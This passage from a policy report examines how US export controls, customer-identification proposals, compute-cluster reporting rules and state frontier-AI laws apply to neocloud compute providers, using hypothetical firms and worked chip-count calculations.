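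A landlord such as Vantage would have no duties under the proposal, because it supplies a building and power rather than computers on which its tenants can run software. In an example from Commerce, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's building. The company would have to report the training, and the building's owner would have no duty. A company can be a landlord at one site and a provider at another. Crusoe would have no duties as the builder of the Abilene site, but Crusoe Cloud would be covered.

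Whether the proposal would cover Nscale depends on where its chips are and which legal entity sells the service. In Portugal, Nscale is a British company selling a service from chips outside the United States, so neither the provider nor the product is American. Its service in Texas is a US product because it operates on US territory, but the proposal would cover it only if the provider were also a US person. An American subsidiary of Nscale would be one. If the British parent sold the service itself, coverage would depend on whether the parent counted as "located in the United States", a phrase that Commerce did not explain.

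### Following a customer through a chain of resellers

A provider's customer is whoever holds the contract, which may not be the company using the chips. In the invented example from the start of this report, the neocloud Tern rents its chips to the large cloud company Halyard, which rents them to the AI developer Orrery. The outcome depends on which of the three are American:

| Tern | Halyard | Orrery | Who identifies Orrery | Who reports its training run |
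|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | Foreign | Halyard | Halyard |
| American | Foreign | Foreign | Halyard, because Tern must require it to | Halyard tells Tern, and Tern tells Commerce |
| Foreign, with chips abroad | American | Foreign | Probably Halyard | Probably Halyard |
| Foreign, with chips abroad | Foreign | Foreign | Nobody | Nobody |
| American | American | American | Halyard, but only to confirm that it is American | Nobody |

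When Halyard is foreign, Tern must make sure that Halyard runs an identification program, and must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that Halyard hasn't fixed serious problems. Halyard has 15 days to report a training run to Tern, which must pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

Tern's duties are less clear when Halyard is American and Orrery is foreign, as when Microsoft rents a neocloud's chips to a foreign developer. The proposed regulations don't cover an account once the provider has verified that the customer and its beneficial owners are American. But Commerce wrote in its introduction that a provider would have to verify identities if an American customer resold part of its account to a foreigner. On that reading, the neocloud would need to ask Microsoft about its customers. Microsoft would have to identify them anyway, so exempting the neocloud's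 account with Microsoft would lose little information, provided that Microsoft complies and Commerce can match Microsoft's report to the right data center.

The third row is marked "probably" because a US product is one that an American "owns" or that operates in the United States. In Portugal, Microsoft owns the Azure service but not Nscale's chips. The definition refers to the product, so Azure should count as a US product there. But if a foreign subsidiary of Microsoft signs the contract with the customer, that subsidiary is not a US provider, and the rule would cover it only if it counted as a foreign reseller of Microsoft's service.

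### Whether the rule misses neoclouds

The proposal would cover neoclouds because they sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), regardless of their market share. The Commerce Department described the IaaS market as dominated by four large providers, but estimated that the proposal would directly affect at least 25 providers, and as many as 1,837 if every telecommunications reseller also sold IaaS.

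The bigger gap is that the duties concern foreign customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI are American. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company and uses its parent's chips. None of these developers' final training runs would have triggered a report, whether the chips belonged to a neocloud, Oracle or a hyperscaler.

The rule could still reveal some large runs by other developers. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 shared Fluidstack's chips at Lake Mariner in New York. If an American company in Fluidstack's group sold that capacity, it would have to identify G42 and report any training run large enough to qualify. It would have no such duty for Anthropic's work there.

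Foreign customers could also respond by renting elsewhere. Some companies warned Commerce in 2021 that its power to restrict accounts would drive business to foreign clouds. Neoclouds such as Nscale now make this easier by offering large clusters in Europe. US export controls may still apply to the chips there, but those rules don't depend on who sells the cloud service.

### Research proposals that rely on compute providers

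*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme aimed more directly at frontier AI than Commerce's. The US government would set a threshold for computing power, high enough to leave most developers unaffected, and could adjust it over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would build the staff and expertise to run the scheme with industry, and would encourage other countries to adopt similar rules. Such a threshold can apply to both American and foreign developers, so it could cover the training runs that Commerce's proposal leaves out.

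In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed four roles for cloud providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. They argued that providers can often use information they already have to tell whether a job is training or inference and how much computing it has used, without reading the customer's data.

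Both schemes are easier to run when a few companies supply most of the computing. Neoclouds have only slightly increased the number of suppliers so far. The known suppliers of the five main developers, together with the neoclouds that supply Microsoft, come to roughly a dozen companies. Regulators can manage that many, particularly when several already publish detailed accounts.

Finding a developer that regulators don't already know about would be harder. Such a developer might choose a little-known neocloud, and more neoclouds can host a large run each year as chips improve. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more providers over time. Raising the threshold would limit that number but leave out runs that would once have counted as large. Egan and Heim's adjustable threshold allows either approach but doesn't determine what the level should be.

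Developers that need no cloud provider are a bigger problem for these schemes than neoclouds are. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly everything, used only about half of the five developers' combined capacity at the end of 2025, and both are now arranging sites of their own. As these sites open, a scheme that relies only on cloud providers will cover less of frontier training, even if every neocloud complies. Placing a similar duty on the developer or the cluster's operator would fix this.

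### Can neoclouds comply?

Smaller neoclouds may have few staff to write and run an identification program. Commerce estimated that writing the program would take a manager 80 hours and that checking each new foreign customer would take 20 minutes. Its estimates for a single company add up to a first-year cost of about $22,000 for a simple business and $120,000 for one with many accounts and foreign resellers.

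These figures look too low. Commerce estimated that a training report would take 20 minutes on average, hardly enough time to find out a foreign developer's security practices and its incidents over four years. But even ten times the higher estimate would be only $1.2 million, about 0.02 percent of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Neoclouds that rent to a few very large customers also have few identities to check. The burden is heavier for a company that rents single chips by the hour to thousands of researchers, though hardly any of those accounts could support a frontier training run. Commerce would let each provider fit its program to its size, and a company that only resells could adopt its supplier's program.

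The neocloud also may not see what is running on bare-metal servers, because the customer controls all the software on them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, argued in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would be simple, but least reliable for customers with something to hide.

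The bill provides a better starting point. A provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the computing it could have done. Take a customer with 5,000 H100s for 60 days (5.18 million seconds), running at full 8-bit speed the whole time:

5,000 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 5.18 × 10⁶ ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If the threshold were 10²⁶, the provider could rule this customer out without looking at its software. It would need to question only customers with much larger or longer rentals, and could check their answers against power use and network traffic. The method fails if a developer splits a run between several providers and stays below the threshold at each. Splitting the run would make it slower and more complicated and require fast links between the sites, but only a regulator that combined the providers' records could detect it.

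Privacy is a more serious concern for small customers than for large ones. CoreWeave already knows who Microsoft is, but a student renting one chip may have given a cloud company only an email address and a card number. Providers would also have to question Americans to find out which customers are foreign. Several of the 21 comments on Commerce's first notice in 2021 raised European and Californian privacy law. Commerce responded that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with national and international obligations. The proposal would require providers to limit access to the records, but it would not require national identification numbers, because Commerce thought verifying them was unnecessary and too burdensome. Commerce also asked whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who turn out to be American, but did not propose requiring it.

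A high computing threshold would protect most people's privacy better than these safeguards, because small customers would never have to identify themselves. That would suit a rule about frontier training but not the 2021 order, since a hacker may need only one cheap server.

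## US export controls and chips rented from abroad

US export controls limit where advanced AI chips can go and who can own them, but until November 2026 they had much less effect on who could rent the chips. A Chinese developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in Malaysia or Texas. A new rule now restricts such rentals outside the United States, and it applies to neoclouds, Oracle and hyperscalers. Like the Commerce Department's customer identification proposal, the rule concerns foreign customers, so it would reveal almost nothing about training by the five main frontier developers.

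### Shipping a chip and renting one

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the identification proposal, requires a license to send advanced chips to China. Since November 2023 it has also required one to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The same rules apply to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo. Below, "Chinese companies" means companies from any of these places.

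Export rules treated renting out a chip differently from shipping it, because a rented chip stays where it is. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the distinction to January 2009, when BIS concluded that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, a view it confirmed in 2014. A Singapore neocloud with 10,000 H100s therefore needed a license to ship them to Shanghai, but generally did not need one to let a company in Shanghai use them over the internet.

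BIS narrowed this freedom slightly in May 2025. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists three guidance documents from that month, including one on data centers that train AI models for Chinese companies. In it, BIS warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training did not meet that condition.

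In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed its older rule that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS (2026) added that genuine data-center operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop their existing work. A Chinese company still couldn't buy the chips for its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but it could rent them from another operator there.

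### The November 2026 rule

By August 2026 BIS was examining how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) describes companies hurrying to reserve capacity before Washington acted.

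The new rule took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to make the treatment of remote access more like that of physical shipments. Under the rule's main requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies.

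"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers, the threshold works out as follows:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

About 300 of Nvidia's GB200 chips would also reach the threshold, and renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $8 million a year. Under the earlier examples' assumptions, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to rentals far too small for a frontier training run, and even a minor neocloud could exceed the threshold with one customer.

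An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among linked data centers, because BIS counts those chips together. A customer could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, but would have trouble using them all for one training run without fast links between the sites.

The rule still controls the movement and use of chips, but it forces suppliers to ask about customers. Nvidia or a server maker that ships to a neocloud needs to know whether the neocloud serves Chinese companies. The neocloud needs to know who ultimately owns its customers, because it can also need a license if it later changes how it uses the chips. Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

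Some operators may also have been in a weaker legal position than they thought. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable" statements about whether earlier data centers serving Chinese companies were lawful.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will reach unauthorized users. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies to American neoclouds as well as hyperscalers, although *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) presents it as an exemption for US hyperscalers.

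Five hypothetical cases show how the two parts work together:

| Case | New license needed? |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave installs chips in Indonesia for American customers | No, but the exporter must file reports |
| Nscale installs chips in Malaysia for European customers | Yes, because Nscale is British |
| Oracle installs 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for a Chinese developer to train on | Yes, because of the customer |
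| Nscale rents 500 H100s in Portugal to a Chinese developer | No, because the rental is below the threshold |
| CoreWeave rents 5,000 H100s in Texas to a Chinese developer | Apparently not |

The second case would be less clear if Microsoft were renting all the chips. The exemption covers American "ultimate consignees or end users", and Nscale would own the machines while Microsoft used them, so BIS would have to decide whether a cloud customer counts as an end user.

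In the last case, CoreWeave buys the chips and installs them in the United States, so it doesn't export them or transfer them within a foreign country. Wiley describes the rule as covering foreign data centers, and BIS's statement refers to data centers in third countries. But Stan says the license requirement applies to data centers anywhere, so BIS may read the rule more broadly. If it doesn't, American data centers remain a large gap, which the identification proposal would have partly filled.

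For frontier training, the rule's main effect is to give BIS some information about Chinese developers. A license application would identify the data center and its Chinese customers, though not necessarily the size or date of a training run. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other three main developers can rent any number of chips without triggering the part of the rule about customers. The monthly reports may show which American companies are installing chips in the five countries, but not what the chips are used to train.

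### License conditions and bills in Congress

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. One condition is that the buyer use "rigorous" procedures to identify its customers and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Another is that a product's total shipments to China and Macau not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers.

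Under this policy, whoever receives the chips in China must therefore check customers, but an American neocloud renting out the same chip model in Ohio doesn't have to. The check is meant only to keep out users such as banned military organizations, and the buyer doesn't have to report large training runs.

Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of American technology through the cloud. The 2018 law behind the controls does not explicitly mention remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Under the act, BIS could regulate a rental itself without first finding that the chip was exported or transferred, which could close the gap for data centers in the United States.

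The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Cloud Security Act, a separate and milder bill from June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

| Measure | Main subject | Position in December 2026 |
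|---|---|---|
| Older export controls | Chips for China, or for Chinese companies anywhere | In force |
| January 2026 license policy | H200-class chips for China, with customer checks by the buyer | Apparently in force |
| November 2026 rule | Chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies | In force, with time for existing data centers to comply |
| Remote Access Security Act | Renting controlled chips through the cloud | Passed by the House, apparently still in the Senate |
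| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reports from cloud providers | Introduced |

### The diffusion rule and the largest clouds

None of these measures depends on the size of the cloud company. An earlier rule did, and it shows how regulators can disadvantage neoclouds without mentioning them. In January 2025, in President Joe Biden's last week in office, BIS issued a framework for the "diffusion" of AI chips around the world. It placed no limits on sales to 18 close allies and kept China and similar countries shut out. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several ways to get chips into the countries in between:

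| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Most buyers | About 1,700 advanced GPUs |
| Universal authorization | Trusted companies based in the US or an allied country | 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing capacity |
| National authorization | Trusted companies based anywhere except a country of concern | 320,000 GPUs over two years |
| No authorization | Everyone else | 50,000 GPUs for the whole country |

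A government that signed an agreement with the United States could double its country cap to 100,000 GPUs.

The 7 percent limit applied to each country outside the allied group. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also required a company with universal authorization to keep at least three quarters of its capacity in the United States and allied countries, and an American company to keep at least half in the United States. The White House said this would let companies expand abroad while "keeping frontier training at home".

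A percentage limit favors companies that are already large. Applied to the fleets that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, it would have allowed the following:

| Company | Worldwide fleet | Maximum in one non-allied country |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million H100e | 350,000 H100e |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million H100e | 245,000 H100e |
| Oracle | 1.0 million H100e | 70,000 H100e |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million H100e | 60,000 H100e |
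| A smaller neocloud | 50,000 H100e | 3,500 H100e |

To put 50,000 H100s in one such country, a company would have needed a worldwide fleet of about 714,000 H100 equivalents. CoreWeave had only 250,000 GPUs when the rule came out, so it could have put about 17,500 there. Probably no neocloud could have used universal authorization for a 50,000-H100 site.

Nscale's data center at Sines would have had the same problem, because Portugal was not one of the 18 allies. The 12,600 chips planned there make up 7.5 percent of the GB300s that Nscale still has on order for Microsoft. Counting only those orders, Nscale would have exceeded the limit in Portugal even after finishing every other site. If Microsoft had bought the same chips instead of renting them from Nscale, they would have been less than 1 percent of its fleet.

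National authorization would have made up for much of this. Its limit of 320,000 GPUs was higher than Microsoft's 7 percent share, so a neocloud could have built one big site in Portugal. But the neocloud would have needed a separate authorization for each country, while a hyperscaler could have used one approval worldwide. Without either kind of authorization, the 32,000 H100e at Sines would have used up nearly two thirds of Portugal's cap, and Nscale's later plan for more than 66,000 Vera Rubin chips there would have exceeded it.

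According to the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, an applicant needed either a record of meeting security standards for large data centers or a credible plan to meet them, so a new neocloud could offer a plan. It also had to be free of ties to foreign military and intelligence users, which is harder for a company with many outside investors to prove than for one with a long public record.

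An October 2024 program had suited smaller companies better. It let BIS-approved foreign data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) noted that the host government also had to give assurances about the technology's security. BIS reviewed the operator and its data centers but set no limit based on how many chips the company owned elsewhere. A neocloud with a single secure site could therefore qualify on much the same terms as Microsoft, though Microsoft could spread the cost of applying over more chips. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes how the diffusion rule replaced this program with the universal and national authorizations.

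The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent, BIS said the rule burdened industry, harmed relations with countries in the middle group and "stifled American innovation". The rule stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule repealed it. Gayed reports that BIS removed the data-center authorization at the same time, so a foreign neocloud that wants to build in Malaysia will apparently need ordinary licenses. The new exemption for the five countries favors American companies of any size, whereas the diffusion rule favored companies with large fleets.

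### Smuggling through smaller clouds

Smaller clouds may be a weak point in export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e to China in 2024 and 2025. It also estimates that Chinese companies openly owned roughly 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, a total that does not explicitly include smuggled chips. Smuggling would therefore have added 30 to 160 percent to that total. The high estimate is nearly twice the number of chips that CoreWeave had received.

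Epoch AI thinks much of this passed through server makers and smaller Asian clouds. That is plausible, because a small cloud company has an ordinary reason to order thousands of chips, and an exporter may know little about its owners or customers. But the estimate doesn't separate the share that went through clouds from the share that went through server makers. Some of the "clouds" may also have been front companies that never rented out a chip, and those would be poor evidence about real neoclouds.

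The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Stan reports that US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, but that alone doesn't establish that it broke the law. It also matters whether Megaspeed shipped the chips or rented them out, because before November 2026 a cloud company could generally keep its chips in Southeast Asia and legally rent them to Chinese customers.

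The case has nevertheless affected policy. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the new rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

### Renting from the largest providers

Chinese companies can rent American chips from major cloud providers. ByteDance rents from Oracle, and just 1 percent of Oracle's fleet at the end of 2025 would be about 10,000 H100e, or 13 times the new threshold.

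The United States can do little to stop the use of a smuggled chip once it is in China. A rented chip stays with the provider, which can cut off the customer if the law changes, and a large provider such as Oracle would have much to lose by ignoring an order to do so. But a large provider can also supply far more chips on one fast network. To address both problems, a rule would have to cover the biggest providers as well as the smaller companies that Epoch AI suspects of smuggling.

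The November rule avoids this problem by basing its threshold on how much computing Chinese customers receive, regardless of the provider's size. ByteDance itself may be the hardest case. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, such as the one ByteDance needs for TikTok, but not the training of general AI models. The same chips can often do both jobs, so Oracle would have to know how ByteDance was using them to tell whether the exemption still applied.

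## US reporting rules based on computing power

Export controls and the customer identification proposal depend on who the customer is, so the government learns little from either about an American developer training on American chips. A rule based on computing power can cover that case. Lawmakers can place the reporting duty on whoever has a large cluster or on whoever trains a large model. A neocloud has duties under a cluster rule but usually none under a developer rule. The United States has proposed both kinds, but only developer rules have become law.

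### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024 BIS, the agency behind the export rules, proposed that American companies notify it every quarter about very large training runs and very large clusters. The text in the Federal Register (2024) covers two activities:

- conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second

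The machines in a cluster must be "transitively connected" by data-center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. The theoretical maximum is the chips' peak speed, regardless of how much of it the operator achieves. BIS excluded the doubled speeds that chip makers list for "sparsity", a shortcut for data with many zeros.

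Each notice would also cover plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify. If all 15 did, each would spend an average of about 330 hours, which a neocloud large enough to own such a cluster could manage.

The proposal defines a US company much as the customer identification proposal does, so coverage of Nscale's Texas site would again depend on whether an American subsidiary held the chips. Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, which has about 84,000 H100e, could qualify if Oracle itself held the chips, but not if an Indonesian subsidiary did.

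BIS never put the rule into effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it as not finalized, based on a copy from November 2024. In January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that had told BIS to write the rule. But BIS was also relying on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. An older order had passed that power to Commerce, and BIS had already used it in January 2024 for a mandatory survey of AI developers. Trump's revocation therefore removed the instruction to write the rule, but not necessarily the power to issue it. A rule on reporting large clusters was still on BIS's agenda in September 2025 but has shown no sign of advancing since.

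### Which neocloud sites would reach the threshold

BIS didn't specify a number format for the cluster threshold, and the choice changes the number of chips by a factor of two:

10²⁰ ÷ (1,979 × 10¹²) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision

The 8-bit reading seems more natural, because a theoretical maximum should be the chip's speed in the fastest format developers use for training. With Nvidia's GB200, the threshold falls to about 20,000 chips at 8-bit precision or 40,000 at 16-bit. Those chips would draw roughly 42 or 84 megawatts of IT power, respectively.

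Epoch AI's site estimates show that several neocloud sites had passed the threshold by mid-2026:

| Site | Chip owner | Date | Capacity | Peak at 8-bit | Peak at 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | CoreWeave | March 2, 2026 | 130,000 H100e | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | May 31, 2026 | 110,000 H100e | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Marble, North Carolina | CoreWeave | May 6, 2026 | 79,000 H100e | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.8 × 10²⁰ |
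| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | April 3, 2026 | 32,000 H100e | 0.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.3 × 10²⁰ |

All three American sites exceed the threshold at 8-bit precision, but only Denton and Lake Mariner exceed it at 16-bit. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for sites like these to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. If all the estimates were 1.5 times too high, all three sites would still exceed the threshold at 8-bit, but none would at 16-bit.

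These comparisons assume that each site is a single cluster. Epoch AI cautions that a data center may not work as one training cluster even if all its servers are networked together. The proposal is less strict about what counts as a cluster, because it considers how the machines are connected and not whether anyone uses them for one job. CoreWeave would have to report Denton even if its customers used every chip to answer users' questions.

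The six-month outlook would give BIS some warning. Denton had about 40,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and passed the 8-bit threshold by late February 2026. A notice due on October 15, 2025 would have covered plans up to mid-April, so BIS would have learned of the expansion about four months before Denton passed the threshold, if CoreWeave had already planned it.

By June 2026, eight companies outside China owned at least one site above the 8-bit threshold on Epoch AI's list: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Oracle, CoreWeave and Fluidstack. That is within BIS's estimate of up to 15 companies, although the list is incomplete and doesn't name an owner for some large sites. A reporting system covering eight companies would be easy to run, and two of the eight, CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are neoclouds.

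### Splitting a fleet across sites

The threshold applies to each cluster separately, so a company with a large fleet might have nothing to report. CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025, 15 times the 8-bit threshold. But its average site drew 20 megawatts and had about 18,000 H100e, about a third of the threshold. If CoreWeave had divided this fleet among 20 unconnected sites of 39,000 H100e each, it would have had no cluster to report.

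This is reasonable for a rule about training but less useful for measuring how much computing neoclouds supply. Reports under the rule would omit most of CoreWeave's smaller sites but include nearly all of a hyperscaler's biggest campuses. Epoch AI's list has a similar skew.

An operator could also stay below the threshold by dividing a building into separate networks. Two networks of 45,000 H100s would each be below it at 8-bit precision, and the operator would have to report only if it later joined them. Most customers who want a cluster this large need the fast network for their jobs, so dividing the cluster would make it less useful to them.

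BIS didn't define "data center networking", so it is unclear whether a fast cable between two campuses would join them into one cluster. If it did, linking several small sites could create a cluster that the operator has to report. Epoch AI describes clusters that span several campuses as uncommon, but says developers have demonstrated them below frontier scale.

Because the duty to report training runs is separate from the duty to report clusters, an American developer that spread a run of more than 10²⁶ operations over five small sites would still have to report the run, even if none of the five hosts had a cluster large enough to report.

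### What BIS would learn from a neocloud

In the invented example, Halyard rents Tern's 48,000 GB200 chips, and Orrery trains on them. The cluster exceeds the threshold in either number format. Tern acquired the chips, so it would have to report them. Halyard might have to as well, because BIS didn't explain whether renting a whole cluster means "coming into possession" of it. Dry Creek, the landlord, provides only the building and probably wouldn't have to report. Orrery would have to report its training run if it were American and the run were large enough.

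BIS would then know that Tern had a large cluster and that Orrery had done a large run, but not necessarily that the run took place on that cluster. Biden's order required reports on a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. BIS's list of question topics covers developers' training plans, security measures, who holds the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. The list doesn't include the names of customers or hosts. BIS left itself free to ask about other matters, so it could have asked for those names without changing the rule.

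The public would learn even less, because the Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. Outside estimates of the neocloud share would be as uncertain as they are now.

### The cluster clause in California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's *SB 1047*, which California's legislature passed in 2024 but which did not become law, would have placed more demanding duties on cluster operators. It defined a cluster using the same computing speed as BIS, 10²⁰ operations per second, and a lower network speed, 100 gigabits per second, so neocloud sites that meet BIS's threshold would also have met California's.

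An operator's duties would begin when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. According to the bill's digest, as reproduced by CalMatters, the operator would need written policies for such customers and would have to identify each one, assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and keep records for the state's attorney general. The operator would also have to be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

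The customer's nationality made no difference, so CoreWeave would have had to find out whether OpenAI and Meta planned to train large models on its chips, which their contract announcements don't reveal. CoreWeave would have kept the answer on file and shared it only if the attorney general requested it, whereas BIS's proposal would have required quarterly reports to the government.

Resale would have weakened the clause. If Tern was the operator, its customer was Halyard, and Halyard could truthfully say it had no plans to train a model itself. Orrery's plans would be disclosed only if Halyard also counted as an operator or if Tern asked about Halyard's customers.

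The cost condition would also have exempted more runs as chips improved. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours in 16-bit format, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. On GB200 chips in 8-bit format, they take about 14 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $3 an hour. The largest runs would still have been covered. Using 100,000 GB200s, roughly the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, for 60 days costs about $430 million at the same hourly price.

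Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

### State laws for developers

California's next bill, SB 53, left out cluster operators. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer that meets only the computing threshold must publish a simpler report, according to a California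 Legislature analysis.

All developers above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology is to advise on whether the law still covers the right developers. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Washington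 think tank AEI.

These laws apply to the company that trains a frontier model, wherever it does the training. OpenAI has the same duties for GPT-6 Astra, which it trained on Oracle's chips at Abilene, as it would if it had used CoreWeave's site at Denton or a building of its own. Oracle has none, and a neocloud would have duties only if it trained a frontier model itself.

The laws affect hosts indirectly. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased models from theft. If those models are on rented machines, the developer needs some assurance about the host's security and will probably seek it in the contract.

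But these laws require developers to disclose little about their training runs. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish how many operations a run used, or when and where it took place.

Congress could still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend them for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override the state laws and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models. Neither has passed. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects this to improve the chances of AI legislation, though the White House may oppose it.

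### The June 2026 order and Amodei's outline

Federal policy has also focused on developers. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare described it in October. The framework apparently gives compute providers no role. Access also comes too late to reveal much about training, since the model is nearly finished by then.

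Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law. Parekh summarizes them as follows:

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use |
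| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve the next one |
| Pacing | Capability thresholds that block training or release unless safety and security have kept up |

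The principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and as Parekh describes them, none gives compute providers a role. Anthropic's earlier proposal, from June, came slightly closer to giving them one. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, that proposal includes security requirements for infrastructure, which a neocloud that runs a developer's infrastructure might have to meet.

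Under Amodei's outline, the government would still learn much more about training than it does under SB 53. A risk assessment at the start of each run would reveal that the run was happening, and officials can use a power to block training only if they know about a run in time to stop it.

### Who can confirm what a developer reports

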